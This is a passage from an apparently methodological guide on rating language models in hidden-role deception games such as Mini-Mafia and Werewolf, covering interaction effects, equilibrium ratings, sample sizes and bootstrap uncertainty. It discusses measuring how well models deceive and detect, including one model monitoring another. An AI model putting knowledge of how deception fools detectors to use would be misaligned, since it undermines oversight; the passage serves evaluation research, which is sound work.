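The published table has the two column headings reversed, almost certainly by mistake. Its headings would make Grok an outstanding Parsnip, but the published discussion describes Grok as much better than the others as the Carrots. In an earlier run of 250 self-play games, GPT-4o Mini's Carrots also won 25%, which matches the 13 wins in 50 but not the 31.

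As the Carrots, Grok has an average win rate that, converted to Elo points, is about 400 points above that of the other four models combined. As the Parsnip, it is only 8 points above, with a standard error of nearly 60. All the models faced the same opponents, so a much better detector need not be a much better deceiver. But whether Grok detects better than it deceives again depends on where the zero of each rating scale is set.

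Grok's Carrots might have been voting out whichever player wrote differently from them. In a further test, four Groks played 50 games with Claude Haiku 3 as the Parsnip and 50 in which Haiku was a Carrot like everyone else. The players knew only that the two versions were equally likely. The Groks voted Haiku out 23 times when it was the Parsnip and 5 times when it wasn't, so writing style can explain only a small part of their success.

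Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined after the tournament and won its first ten games as the Parsnip against Grok. It played mostly as the Parsnip, so those games can't show whether it is also better than Grok at detecting.

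## When a model's strength depends on the opponent

The additive model gives each language model one score per role, as if its skill were worth the same against every opponent. The *interaction* in a cell is the part of the result that this assumption misses:

interaction = observed log-odds − (μ + a_i − b_j)

To look for interaction without estimating any abilities, an evaluator can check whether the gap between two models in the same role changes across opponents by more than chance would explain.

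### Do the skills add?

Costa and Vicente changed only the detective between games and used one model for the other two seats. The table shows how many games in 100 the town won with DeepSeek V3.1 as the detective and with Llama 3.1 8B, which often doesn't reveal its role.

| Mafioso and villager | Llama as detective | DeepSeek as detective | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 28 | 98 | 4.84 |
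| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 70 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 19 | 64 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23 | 65 | 1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 26 | 57 | 1.33 |

If skills simply added, the five numbers in the last column would differ only by chance. A gain of 1.33, the figure for Mistral, would have raised the town's wins in the Grok row from 28 to about 60, but the town won 98. Chance alone would produce a spread this wide less than once in a thousand tries. The likely reason is that a good detective helps only if the villager takes into account what the detective says, and Grok does this much more than Mistral.

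### Mini-Mafia's formula

Costa and Vicente build this dependence into their formula. Each model gets three numbers: m for how well it deceives as the mafioso, d for how well it discloses what it knows as the detective, and v for how strongly it responds as the villager. They start from three axioms about p, the mafia's chance of winning:

1. The mafioso's and the detective's skills matter only through the gap between them, m − d.
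2. If that gap is zero, the villager votes at random and p is 1/2.
3. If v is zero, the villager also votes at random and p is again 1/2.

By the first axiom, the log-odds are some function of v and of the gap, which we can call x. Near zero, any smooth function of two variables is roughly

c₀ + c₁v + c₂x + c₃v² + c₄vx + c₅x²

The second axiom requires this to be zero whenever x is zero, whatever v is, so c₀, c₁ and c₃ must all be zero. The third requires it to be zero whenever v is zero, which removes c₂ and c₅. Only c₄vx is left, and a suitable choice of units for v makes c₄ equal to 1. The result is

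log-odds(p) = v(m − d)

The table shows the mafia's chance of winning for a few values.

| Villager's v | Mafioso ahead by 1 | Equal | Detective ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

In the first row the villager ignores the conversation, so nothing the other two do matters. An additive model can't represent this, because under that model a better mafioso always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

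The table also shows that v differs somewhat from detective ability as defined earlier. A responsive villager helps the town when the detective is more convincing than the mafioso, and hurts it when the mafioso is more convincing. The detective is usually more convincing, so a high v usually helps. But when Llama was the detective, the town won 28 games with Grok as the villager and 26 with Mistral, so Grok's responsiveness seems to have helped little, though the mafiosi also differed. A negative v is also possible, and would mean that the villager tends to believe whoever argues worse.

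Like the additive model, this one needs conventions to fix its parameters, because adding the same number to every m and d changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every m and d while halving every v. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. The formula has no separate constant for role advantage, so the town's general edge in this game shows up as higher values of d.

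The third axiom is only approximately true. When a villager votes at random, three-way ties can raise the town's chance somewhat above half, as in the 58% baseline without discussion.

### Fitting and testing the formula

With ten models there are 1,000 ways to fill the three seats, and Costa and Vicente tested 140 of them, with 100 games each. For each role, they tested all ten models with each of five models filling both other seats, which makes 50 combinations per role. The five self-play combinations belong to all three sets, so the total is 140 instead of 150. Every tested combination has the same model in at least two seats, so the experiment included none of the 720 combinations of three different models.

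They fitted the 30 numbers by Bayesian inference. Each number starts with a wide bell curve centered on zero, which assumes little about its value. The results of the 14,000 games then narrow the curves, and the final width of each curve shows how uncertain that number is.

To test whether the formula could predict games it had not been fitted to, they split the 140 combinations into five groups of 28 and predicted each group using the formula fitted to the other four. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and observed win rates, was 0.0073. Guessing the same win rate for every combination scored 0.0312, so the formula's error was 76.6% lower.

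Costa and Vicente describe the constant guess as 50%, but on their published counts, guessing 50% every time would score about 0.052. Always guessing the mafia's overall win rate, about 35%, would score 0.031. That baseline is harder to beat, so the result is better than their description suggests.

A Brier score of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical error of 8.5 percentage points. Even predictions that matched the true win rates would miss by about 4.5 points, because 100 games give only a rough measure of a win rate. So the formula predicts well but leaves some real differences unexplained. The comparison with a constant guess is an easy test. An additive formula that gives each model a score in each of the three roles has the same number of free parameters. Testing it on the same held-out combinations would show how much the multiplication contributes.

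### Who detects and who discloses

Grok 3 Mini is the best detector by the fitted scores, and it also leads clearly in the raw counts. The town won 84% of its games with Grok as the villager and 72% with the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 comes narrowly last. Its votes as villager were right about half the time, and the town won 54% of those games, compared with 56% for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

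GPT-5 Mini ranks first as the detective, but the raw win rates are much closer in this role. The town won 74% of games with GPT-5 Mini as the detective and between 71% and 73% with Grok, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek. With 500 games each, chance could easily have changed the order of these five. It is safer to conclude that most of the capable models disclose about equally well and that Llama discloses badly.

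### Where the formula fails

The formula was least accurate where it predicted a high chance of a mafia win. Costa and Vicente expected this because their derivation keeps only the first few terms of the expansion, and the omitted terms grow when v and the gap between mafioso and detective are large.

The formula also cannot describe a mafioso–detective pair that favours the town with one villager and the mafia with another if v is positive for both villagers. With Mistral 7B as both mafioso and detective, the town won 70 games when Grok was the villager but only 43 when Claude Opus 4.1 was. Opus's results with the other four pairs, where it was the second-best villager, suggest the town should have won about 63.

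One of the games that Costa and Vicente print suggests how this might happen. Mistral 7B, playing a detective named Charlie, referred to "Charlie and myself" as if they were two people. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, took this as a sign of guilt and voted against the detective. A careful reader can notice that an honest player's messages are odd and draw the wrong conclusion, a mistake that a careless reader avoids by not noticing. Costa and Vicente chose the game because it was funny, so it is only an illustration. But if it is typical, a single disclosure score for each model is not enough, because a clumsy message does more harm with some villagers than with others.

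The scores also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, the models' new deception scores correlated with the original ones at only about 0.5.

### Standardised scores as a simpler alternative

Costa and Vicente's secondary analysis, which standardises each mafioso's win rate within each town and then averages, is closely related to the formula. For a fixed town, v(m − d) is a straight line in m, whose slope is v and whose height depends on v and d. Standardising also gives each town its own height and slope, because it subtracts the town's average and divides by its spread. The difference is that the analysis uses win rates instead of log-odds.

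Unlike standardising, the formula links the towns, because a villager's v has to account for how much the mafioso matters, how much the detective matters, and how often the town wins. The formula can therefore predict untested combinations, while standardised scores only rank models within one role. The fit also gives little weight to a town with a flat line, because its games reveal little about the mafioso, whereas standardising weights every town equally.

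In return, the simpler method needs fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require the axioms, and anyone can check it with a calculator. Costa and Vicente found that the two methods gave closely matching rankings, so the rankings don't depend much on the method of analysis. But because both methods use the same games, comparing them would not reveal a fluke in the games.

### Cycles

So far the interactions have mostly changed the size of a lead, but they can also produce a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three models play a game whose rules favour neither side. The table shows how often the hidden side wins.

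| Hidden model | Detecting: A | Detecting: B | Detecting: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

When models A and B swap roles, A wins 70% of its games in each role. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. This could happen if A always accuses its accuser, which works on B but not on C, while B and C each have a different tactic that works on the model they beat.

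Every model averages 50% in both roles, so any rating based on averages rates all three equally and predicts 50% in every cell. That prediction is off by 20 percentage points in six of the nine cells. The additive model can't fit a cycle either, because after a role swap it compares a_A + b_A with a_B + b_B, and ranking the three models by these sums always gives a consistent order. A real cycle therefore proves that there is interaction, although interaction can also occur without a cycle.

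Cycles seem to be rare in the published data. Five models played both sides in Mini-Mafia, and comparing each pair after a role swap puts them in the order DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral, with each model beating all those after it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models when they counted, for each pair, how often one model was on the winning side and the other on the losing side. Random samples of only 1,000 games from the same data had about two cycles on average, compared with 0.047 in random samples of the full size.

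A cycle in a small tournament is thus more likely to be noise than a real rock-paper-scissors relationship. But the Werewolf data can't rule out real cycles between models, because each team mixes different models and the six other players dilute any weakness that B has against A in particular. Tournaments in which each team consists of a single model would be a more sensitive test.

### Near-copies in the opponent panel

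If there is interaction, a model's average depends on which opponents are in the panel. Suppose B's developer releases two more versions that play exactly like B, and the evaluator adds both. The panel now contains A, C and three versions of B, so the averages change even though the earlier results are the same.

| Model | Average in each role, original panel | Average in each role, with two copies of B |
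|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 42% |

A now looks like the best deceiver and the best detector because it happens to beat B. With two copies of C, B would have ranked first instead.

The ranking can also change without a cycle. In Mini-Mafia, DeepSeek averages 39.8 wins as mafioso over the five towns and Grok averages 35.4, but Grok did better against the Mistral town, with 59 wins to DeepSeek's 51. If three more towns that behaved like Mistral joined the panel, Grok would average 44.3 and DeepSeek 44.0. Chance may explain part of these small differences, but the ranking could still depend on which towns are in the panel, however many games were played per cell.

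If skills did add on the log-odds scale, adding copies of a model would not change the ranking. An extra weak town, for example, would raise every mafioso's average log-odds by the same amount. The problem therefore comes from interactions between particular mafia and town models. Role rotation already handles differences in opponents' overall strength.

Real panels contain many models from the same companies. The eight models in the Werewolf tournament are two each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Two models from one company may behave alike enough to count as near-copies, and an evaluator can get some idea of whether they do by recalculating the ratings with one company's models left out at a time. If the order of the remaining models changes, the ranking depends on the panel and shouldn't be presented as general.

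### Weights from an equilibrium

Game theory can be used to weight the opponents instead of counting each one equally. Suppose two players each pick a model from the panel, and the two models play each other in both roles. Each player wants to have picked the winner. In the example with A, B and C, if one player picked B more than a third of the time, the other could exploit this by picking A. The only stable arrangement, or equilibrium, is for both players to pick each model a third of the time. If the panel includes copies of B, B and its copies share that third. Against opponents weighted this way, A, B and C each win 50% of the time, with or without the copies.

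Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating method clone invariant if adding an exact copy of an entry leaves all the existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. They use a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors to demonstrate the problem with plain averages, which put rock first, but put scissors first when most of the population plays something close to paper. The equilibrium-based ratings give all three moves equal ratings in both cases.

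Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to leaderboards on which models answer prompts sent in by the public. They imagine three players. One picks a prompt and is rewarded when the prompt separates two models, and the other two each pick a model and try to have the better answer. To test the method, they took 17 models and 500 prompts and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 such copies, Gemini's Elo rank had fallen a long way from the top. Its equilibrium rank stayed first even with 500. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge of the answers, so its first place means little, but the test concerns whether the rank moves.)

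Games with three players usually have many equilibria, and different ones can give different ratings. A common choice is the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Liu and colleagues show that this brings back the problem with copies. With two options and no other constraint, an even spread gives each half the weight. Adding two copies of one option makes four entries, and an even spread then gives that option three quarters. Liu and colleagues therefore use affinity entropy, a modified measure that treats copies as one option. Marris and colleagues avoid the choice by calculating ratings that are the same for every equilibrium their method allows.

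### How the Werewolf ratings work

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapt the method of Liu and colleagues to Werewolf by replacing prompts with roles. Liu and Gemp also worked on the Werewolf ratings. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each model i and role r, calculate the win rate v_ir over all the games that the model played in that role. Eight models and four roles (werewolf, seer, doctor and villager) give 32 win rates.
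2. Set up an imaginary game with three players. Two of them each pick a model, and the third picks a role. If they pick models A and B and role r, the first player scores v_Ar − v_Br, the second scores the opposite, and the third scores the size of the difference.
3. Find an equilibrium of this game. The result is a probability w_rB for each combination of a role r and a rival model B.
4. Rate each model by its average margin over the rivals and roles drawn with these probabilities:

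rating of model i = sum over r and B of w_rB × (v_ir − v_Br)

The third player's reward shifts weight towards roles in which the models' win rates differ. A role in which every model wins equally often gets less weight because the third player gets no reward for picking it.

In step 3, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a correlated equilibrium. It works like a lottery that draws a role and two models together and tells each player only their own part, and no player can expect to gain by picking something other than the part they were given. They prefer this to a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, because a Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on a single role and make the ratings depend on luck in that role. They use the correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy.

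Before solving the game, they also replace each difference between two models' win rates with the probability that one rate would exceed the other if both were drawn at random from normal distributions. If their description is taken literally, each distribution has the standard deviation of a single game's result, about 0.5. For a model that wins 60% of its games as villager and one that wins 50%, the probability that the first model's rate is higher is then only 56%, and playing more games would not change that.

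A role's contribution is its part of the sum. It combines how much better the model is than its rivals in that role with the role's weight in the equilibrium. A small contribution from the werewolf role could therefore mean that the model is an average werewolf or that the role has little weight.

The win rates from step 1 are already averages over everyone a model played with and against, so the equilibrium can't reflect who beats whom. Applied to A, B and C with the two extra copies of B, the calculation would start from 58%, 50% and 42% in both roles and put A first, just as the plain average does. It mainly reweights the roles. When games are dealt randomly, a model plays half of them as an ordinary villager, so a plain average gives that role half the weight, while the equilibrium can give it more or less. Protection against copies of a model would require a table of results for each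 pair of models in each role, and an entropy measure that accounts for copies. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only maximum entropy.

### Ratings of eight models

The table shows the equilibrium ratings next to Elo ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated the Elo ratings from the pairwise counts they used to look for cycles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 random resamples of the games. The models are those available in February 2026.

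| Model | Equilibrium rating, % | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
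| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Both methods rank the models in the same order. In the breakdown by role, playing the seer lowers the totals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, perhaps because they struggle to share what they know without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini has large negative contributions in all four roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the contributions of both Gemini models as positive across the roles, but Flash's total is slightly below zero, so at least one of its four contributions must be negative.

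In a separate analysis, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another. For each role, they compared line-ups that differ in one member and averaged the differences. Gemini 3 Pro improved the team in every role, whichever model it replaced. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benefit depended on the role and on which model it replaced. This measure is close to the definition of ability used here and is easier to explain than an equilibrium.

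Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared the equilibrium ratings with a team version of Elo and with OpenSkill, a rating system similar to TrueSkill. The rankings agreed, but the equilibrium ratings had narrower intervals, and the other two methods separated the best models poorly. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer the equilibrium method.

The table gives less support to that preference. The two scales have different units, so gaps should be judged relative to the intervals. By that measure, the equilibrium ratings separate Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 better than the Elo ratings do. But they hardly separate GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5, or the two Grok models, and the Elo ratings do better on both pairs. The narrow interval at the top may also be partly a result of the rating method. If one model is best in nearly every role, the equilibrium mostly compares it with itself,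 so the margin is close to zero in every resample.

### Gains and costs of equilibrium weighting

When the calculation does use head-to-head results, equilibrium weighting lets an evaluator add opponents without first deciding which are too similar. It also removes the incentive to specialise in whichever skill is tested most often. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly released whichever new model scored highest. Under Elo, the models came to specialise in the skill that the initial prompts tested most often, whereas under equilibrium ratings they improved across several skills. A deception benchmark with many similar detectors could likewise reward developers for exploiting a weakness those detectors share.

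The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues report that near-copies shift the equilibrium ranks gradually, but an evaluator can't promise they will have no effect.

Equilibrium ratings are also harder to interpret than Elo ratings. An Elo lead of 151 points means Gemini 3 Pro should win about 70% of the games in which it and GPT-5 mini finish on different sides. A lead of 6.88 points in equilibrium rating is an average margin over rivals and roles, with weights set by the rating calculation, and it doesn't predict the result of any particular game. Because the weights depend on the results, adding one model can change which roles count, and so change the gap between two older models that haven't played any more games.

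Equilibrium ratings also tend to produce ties at the top. When Marris and colleagues rated models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, four models shared first place because each was better than the others at something. They see the tie as a fair summary of models with different strengths, but it won't help a reader who has to choose one.

Sometimes an evaluator should count copies. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model would deceive the assistants people use, and most of those assistants run on versions of one model. An average that weights each assistant by how much people use it then answers the question better than an equilibrium does. Equal, use-based and equilibrium weights can all be applied to the same table of cells, so an evaluator who publishes the full table lets readers choose the weights that suit their question.

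## How many games each pairing needs

All the ratings depend on win counts, which would change if the same models replayed the same schedule. A model that wins 47 of 100 games as the mafioso could easily win 41 or 53 the next time. Playing more games makes the win rate vary less, but it costs more. He and colleagues paid model providers about $170 for a tournament of 4,588 games, not counting the cost of the seven models they ran on their own hardware.

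### The margin of error of a win rate

Score each game 1 if the hidden side wins and 0 if it loses, and let p be the true chance of a win. The variance of one score is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent games divides it by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a true rate of 50%, this gives the following margins.

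| Games | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Elo lead at the top of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | ±31 | 252 |
| 27 | 9.6 | ±19 | 138 |
| 40 | 7.9 | ±15 | 111 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±10 | 69 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4 | 30 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. The simple formula works badly for win rates near 0% and 100%. For example, Mistral 7B won 2 of 100 games against Grok 3 Mini's town, and the formula gives 2% ± 2.7 percentage points, a range that includes negative win rates. The Wilson interval, which covers the true win rates compatible with the observed count, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

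### Telling two models apart

When two models play the same role in separate games, the variance of the difference between their win rates is the sum of the two win rates' variances. If both models win about half of their n games, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). With 100 games each, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the difference must be about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

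If the true difference is 10 points, the result will reach that threshold only 29% of the time, and the observed gap will then be at least 14 points. Small tournaments therefore miss most real differences of this size and overstate the ones they find.

The chance of detecting a real difference is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The true difference d then has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that bad luck takes the result below it only one time in five. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

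n = 3.92/d²

Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 98 games for each model, a 10-point difference about 390, and a 5-point difference about 1,570. Tests outside games are often too small as well. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect the differences researchers claimed.

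Costa and Vicente played 100 games per pairing, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points against one town. Each mafioso played 500 games across the five towns, enough to detect a difference of about 9 points in the average result.

### Three games in a cell

He and colleagues played three games per cell, so each rating for one role in one game rests on 27 games. The standard error of the win rate is then 9.6 percentage points, or about 67 Elo points near an even win rate. The role gap between two such ratings has a standard error of about √2 × 67, or 95 Elo points. This figure is rough because lopsided results make the error larger and the regularised fit makes it smaller.

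As a group, the role gaps are much too large to be due to chance. If all 60 true gaps were zero, about 18 measured gaps would exceed 100 points in size by chance, and the median size would be about 64. In the data, 37 exceed 100 points and the median is 190. Individual gaps are less certain. Qwen2.5-3B's gap of +447 in Resistance is 4.7 standard errors from zero, but Qwen3-1.7B's gap of +52 in Chameleon is only about half a standard error from zero.

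Foaster's seven-model schedule gives each model 30 games as the werewolves, so a werewolf rating has a standard error of at least 60 Elo points. Foaster rates Kimi-K2 at 1168 and Grok 4 at 1134 in that role, and this 34-point gap is too small to show which model is the better deceiver.

### Several results from one game

All these calculations count games, because counting players instead would make a tournament look more precise than it is. When two werewolves beat four villagers, the six players' results all follow from one outcome.

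He and colleagues fit their ratings to pairs of opposing players. A Werewolf game with two werewolves and four villagers produces eight pairs, and the same side wins all eight. The six hidden-role games average 5.5 pairs per game played, so a model's 324 games become 1,782 outcomes. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling these outcomes, which gives about ±15 Elo points for the hidden-role ratings. That is almost exactly the width obtained by treating the 1,782 outcomes as independent, whereas counting each game once gives about ±38.

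The published intervals for hidden-role ratings don't overlap for 35 of the 45 pairs of models. With intervals of ±38, that number falls to about 30. The two strongest GPT models still lead, and the four smallest models are still clearly behind the rest. But GPT-4o is no longer clearly ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B, and Qwen3-1.7B is no longer clearly last. Non-overlap is a strict test, and testing each difference directly would separate about 33 pairs. Counting pairs also gives a Werewolf game nearly three times the weight of a Spyfall game, which has only three pairs.

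The same problem affects ordinary tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

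Votes are an intermediate case, because villagers who hear the same discussion often vote alike but don't have to. If each game has m votes and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent votes. In the Werewolf games of He and colleagues, Gemma3-27B's villagers cast 147 votes in 27 games, about 5.4 per game, and 65% were for a werewolf, compared with 41% for random voting. If r is 0.5, the standard error rises from 3.9 to about 7 percentage points. The 24-point advantage over random voting is still more than three standard errors, but a smaller advantage might not be statistically significant after this correction.

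He and colleagues also checked the stability of their rankings by splitting the games into halves. Ratings from the earlier and later halves of the deals had a rank correlation of 0.88, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o came first and second in every half. These splits keep whole games together, so they are better evidence than the intervals. But they test the overall ranking across 18 games, only six of which have hidden roles, and the models range from very small to fairly strong. A high correlation among such varied models doesn't mean that neighbouring models are in the right order, and it is weak evidence about a rating for one role in one game. The stability figures for single games come from the same resampled pairs as the intervals, so they are probably too optimistic.

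### How to resample whole games

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the recorded games as a stand-in for all the games that the models could have played. For a hidden-role tournament, it works like this:

1. Store each game as a single record, with the models, their roles and the winner.
2. Draw as many games as the tournament had, at random and with replacement, so that some games appear twice and others not at all.
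3. Calculate all the ratings again from the drawn games.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each rating.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample their 31,472 Werewolf games this way. For poker, they resample blocks of 100 hands, because the models see the earlier hands in a block and can adapt to their opponent.

Resampling games separately within each cell keeps the schedule balanced, but it underestimates the variance from chance when cells are small. A cell with three wins in three games would produce three wins in every resample, as if its win rate were known to be 100%. Across many three-game cells, the method underestimates this variance by a third on average.

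To compare two models, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their ratings in every resample. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap can mislead, especially when the scale is anchored by fixing one model's rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fix GPT-5 mini's Werewolf rating at 0, so its printed interval has no width, and every other model's interval includes the uncertainty about GPT-5 mini. Subtracting one of those other ratings from another, such as GPT-5.2's from Gemini 3 Flash Preview's, cancels that shared error.

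### More opponents or more games against each

Resampling games shows how much the ratings would vary if the same models played again, but not how they would change with other opponents. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model deceives detectors in general has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose a model plays n games against each of B opponents drawn at random from a large population. Let s be the standard deviation of its true win rate across opponents, after allowing for how strong each opponent is on average, so that s measures the interaction. The variance of the model's average win rate is then approximately

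variance = s²/B + p(1 − p)/(Bn)

Miller splits the variance of a test score in the same way, with questions in place of opponents and repeated answers in place of games. The first term shrinks only with more opponents, while the second depends only on the total number of games, Bn. The table shows different ways to divide 600 games, with p = 0.5 and s = 0.10.

| Opponents | Games against each | Error from the choice of opponents | Error from chance in the games | Total standard error |
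|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Six opponents with 100 games each give a standard error of 4.6 points, and 30 opponents with 20 games each give 2.7. Even with unlimited games, the error with six opponents would not fall below 4.1 points.

The Mini-Mafia counts allow a rough estimate of s. Subtracting each mafioso's average, each town's average and the variation expected from chance leaves about 4 points, or s = 0.04. With this value, the two schedules differ much less, at 2.6 and 2.2 points. But this estimate applies only when all the mafiosi face the same towns, whose average results have a standard deviation of 17 points.

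He and colleagues found that results depended little on the opponent in their full set of games. When they grouped each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones, the win rate was within 2 points of the Elo prediction in 21 of 25 groups. But each group contains several opponents, so a strength against one and a weakness against another could cancel out. The formula also assumes randomly drawn opponents, and a panel of 30 models from four companies may provide only about as much information as ten randomly drawn models.

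If the claim is about one pairing, all the games should go into that pairing. For example, a company might plan to use Grok 3 Mini to monitor DeepSeek V3.1 and want to know how often DeepSeek would fool it in this game. With 600 games of that pairing, the standard error is about 2 points. Spreading the games over 30 opponents would leave only 20 for that pairing, with a standard error of 11 points. The same applies to an evaluator who suspects that one model has a trick that works on another.

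### What many comparisons do to a ranking

Ranking ten models takes 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. The models would also appear clearly ranked. With 27 games each, the luckiest would win about 65% of its games and the unluckiest about 35%, a gap of roughly 210 Elo points. With 500 games each, the gap in win rates would be about 7 percentage points.

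The top model's rating is probably too high, because the winner of a close field is usually lucky as well as good. Some of its lead should disappear in a new set of games.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors, and detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power takes about 840 games per model instead of 390. For the 60 role gaps, the threshold is about 3.3. Qwen2.5-3B's +447 in Resistance passes it, but GPT-5-mini's −220, at 2.3 standard errors, doesn't. An evaluator who names a few comparisons before the tournament needs a much smaller correction.

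It also helps to report a range of ranks for each model. Even 31,472 games were not enough for Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues to order every neighbouring pair with certainty. In their Werewolf resamples, Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second or third, GPT-5.2 came anywhere from second to fourth, and the two Grok models each came sixth or seventh.

### Mirrored deals

In poker, a player can win a hand because of better cards rather than better play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the cards for 100 hands in advance, have two models play them, then swap the models' seats and replay the same cards. Each model thus gets the other's good and bad cards. Some luck remains because the two runs diverge as the models respond to different histories. Each pairing plays 20,000 hands, using 10,000 different deals.

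If two results with equal variances have correlation r because they share a deal, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives the variance of their difference as 1 − r times what it would be without pairing. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of games needed.

In hidden-role games, using matching deals seems to reduce the number of games needed only slightly. He and colleagues tested strategy advice on matching deals. A playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote from its own games raised its rating in the hidden role by an estimated 76 Elo points, averaged over three games, with an interval from 3 to 152, or about ±75. Treating the games with and without the playbook as unrelated gives about ±76, so the matching deals hardly narrowed the interval.

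The deal in these games sets each player's seat and role, but most of the rest depends on the conversation. Even the choice of last speaker in Mini-Mafia, which can shift the win rate by 13 points, explains only about 1.3% of the variance in who wins. Balancing it therefore reduces the number of games needed by about one in 80.

### More information from each game

The sampling temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce randomness, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling can achieve. In a game with four fixed names and six speaking orders, a low temperature could also make many conversations nearly identical, so 100 games would provide much less information than 100 independent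 ones.

Miller instead recommends using the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, when they are available and the model doesn't reason before answering. Mini-Mafia's vote fits this well, since the reply must begin with a player's name. If a villager gives the mafioso's name a probability of 70%, the evaluator can record 0.7 instead of a single sampled vote. This removes the randomness of sampling the vote, but the conversation before it still varies from game to game.

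### Pooling cells through a model

A rating model uses all the results to estimate the win rate in each cell. In one game of He and colleagues' tournament, there are 90 cells with three results each, so the win rate in a single cell has a standard error of up to 29 percentage points. An additive model describes all 90 cells with 19 free parameters. If the model is correct, its predictions have an average standard error of about 13 points, roughly what separate estimates would have with 14 results per cell.

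The gain depends on the formula being nearly right. After allowing for chance in the observed win rates, Costa and Vicente's formula is off by about 7 points on held-out combinations, roughly the error of a win rate estimated from 40 games. This makes it very useful for a combination that nobody has played. If a combination already has 100 games, the observed win rate is more accurate than the formula alone, and a weighted average of the two would be better still. The 40-game figure may not hold for combinations of three different models, which Costa and Vicente did not test.

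### More games where the ranks are uncertain

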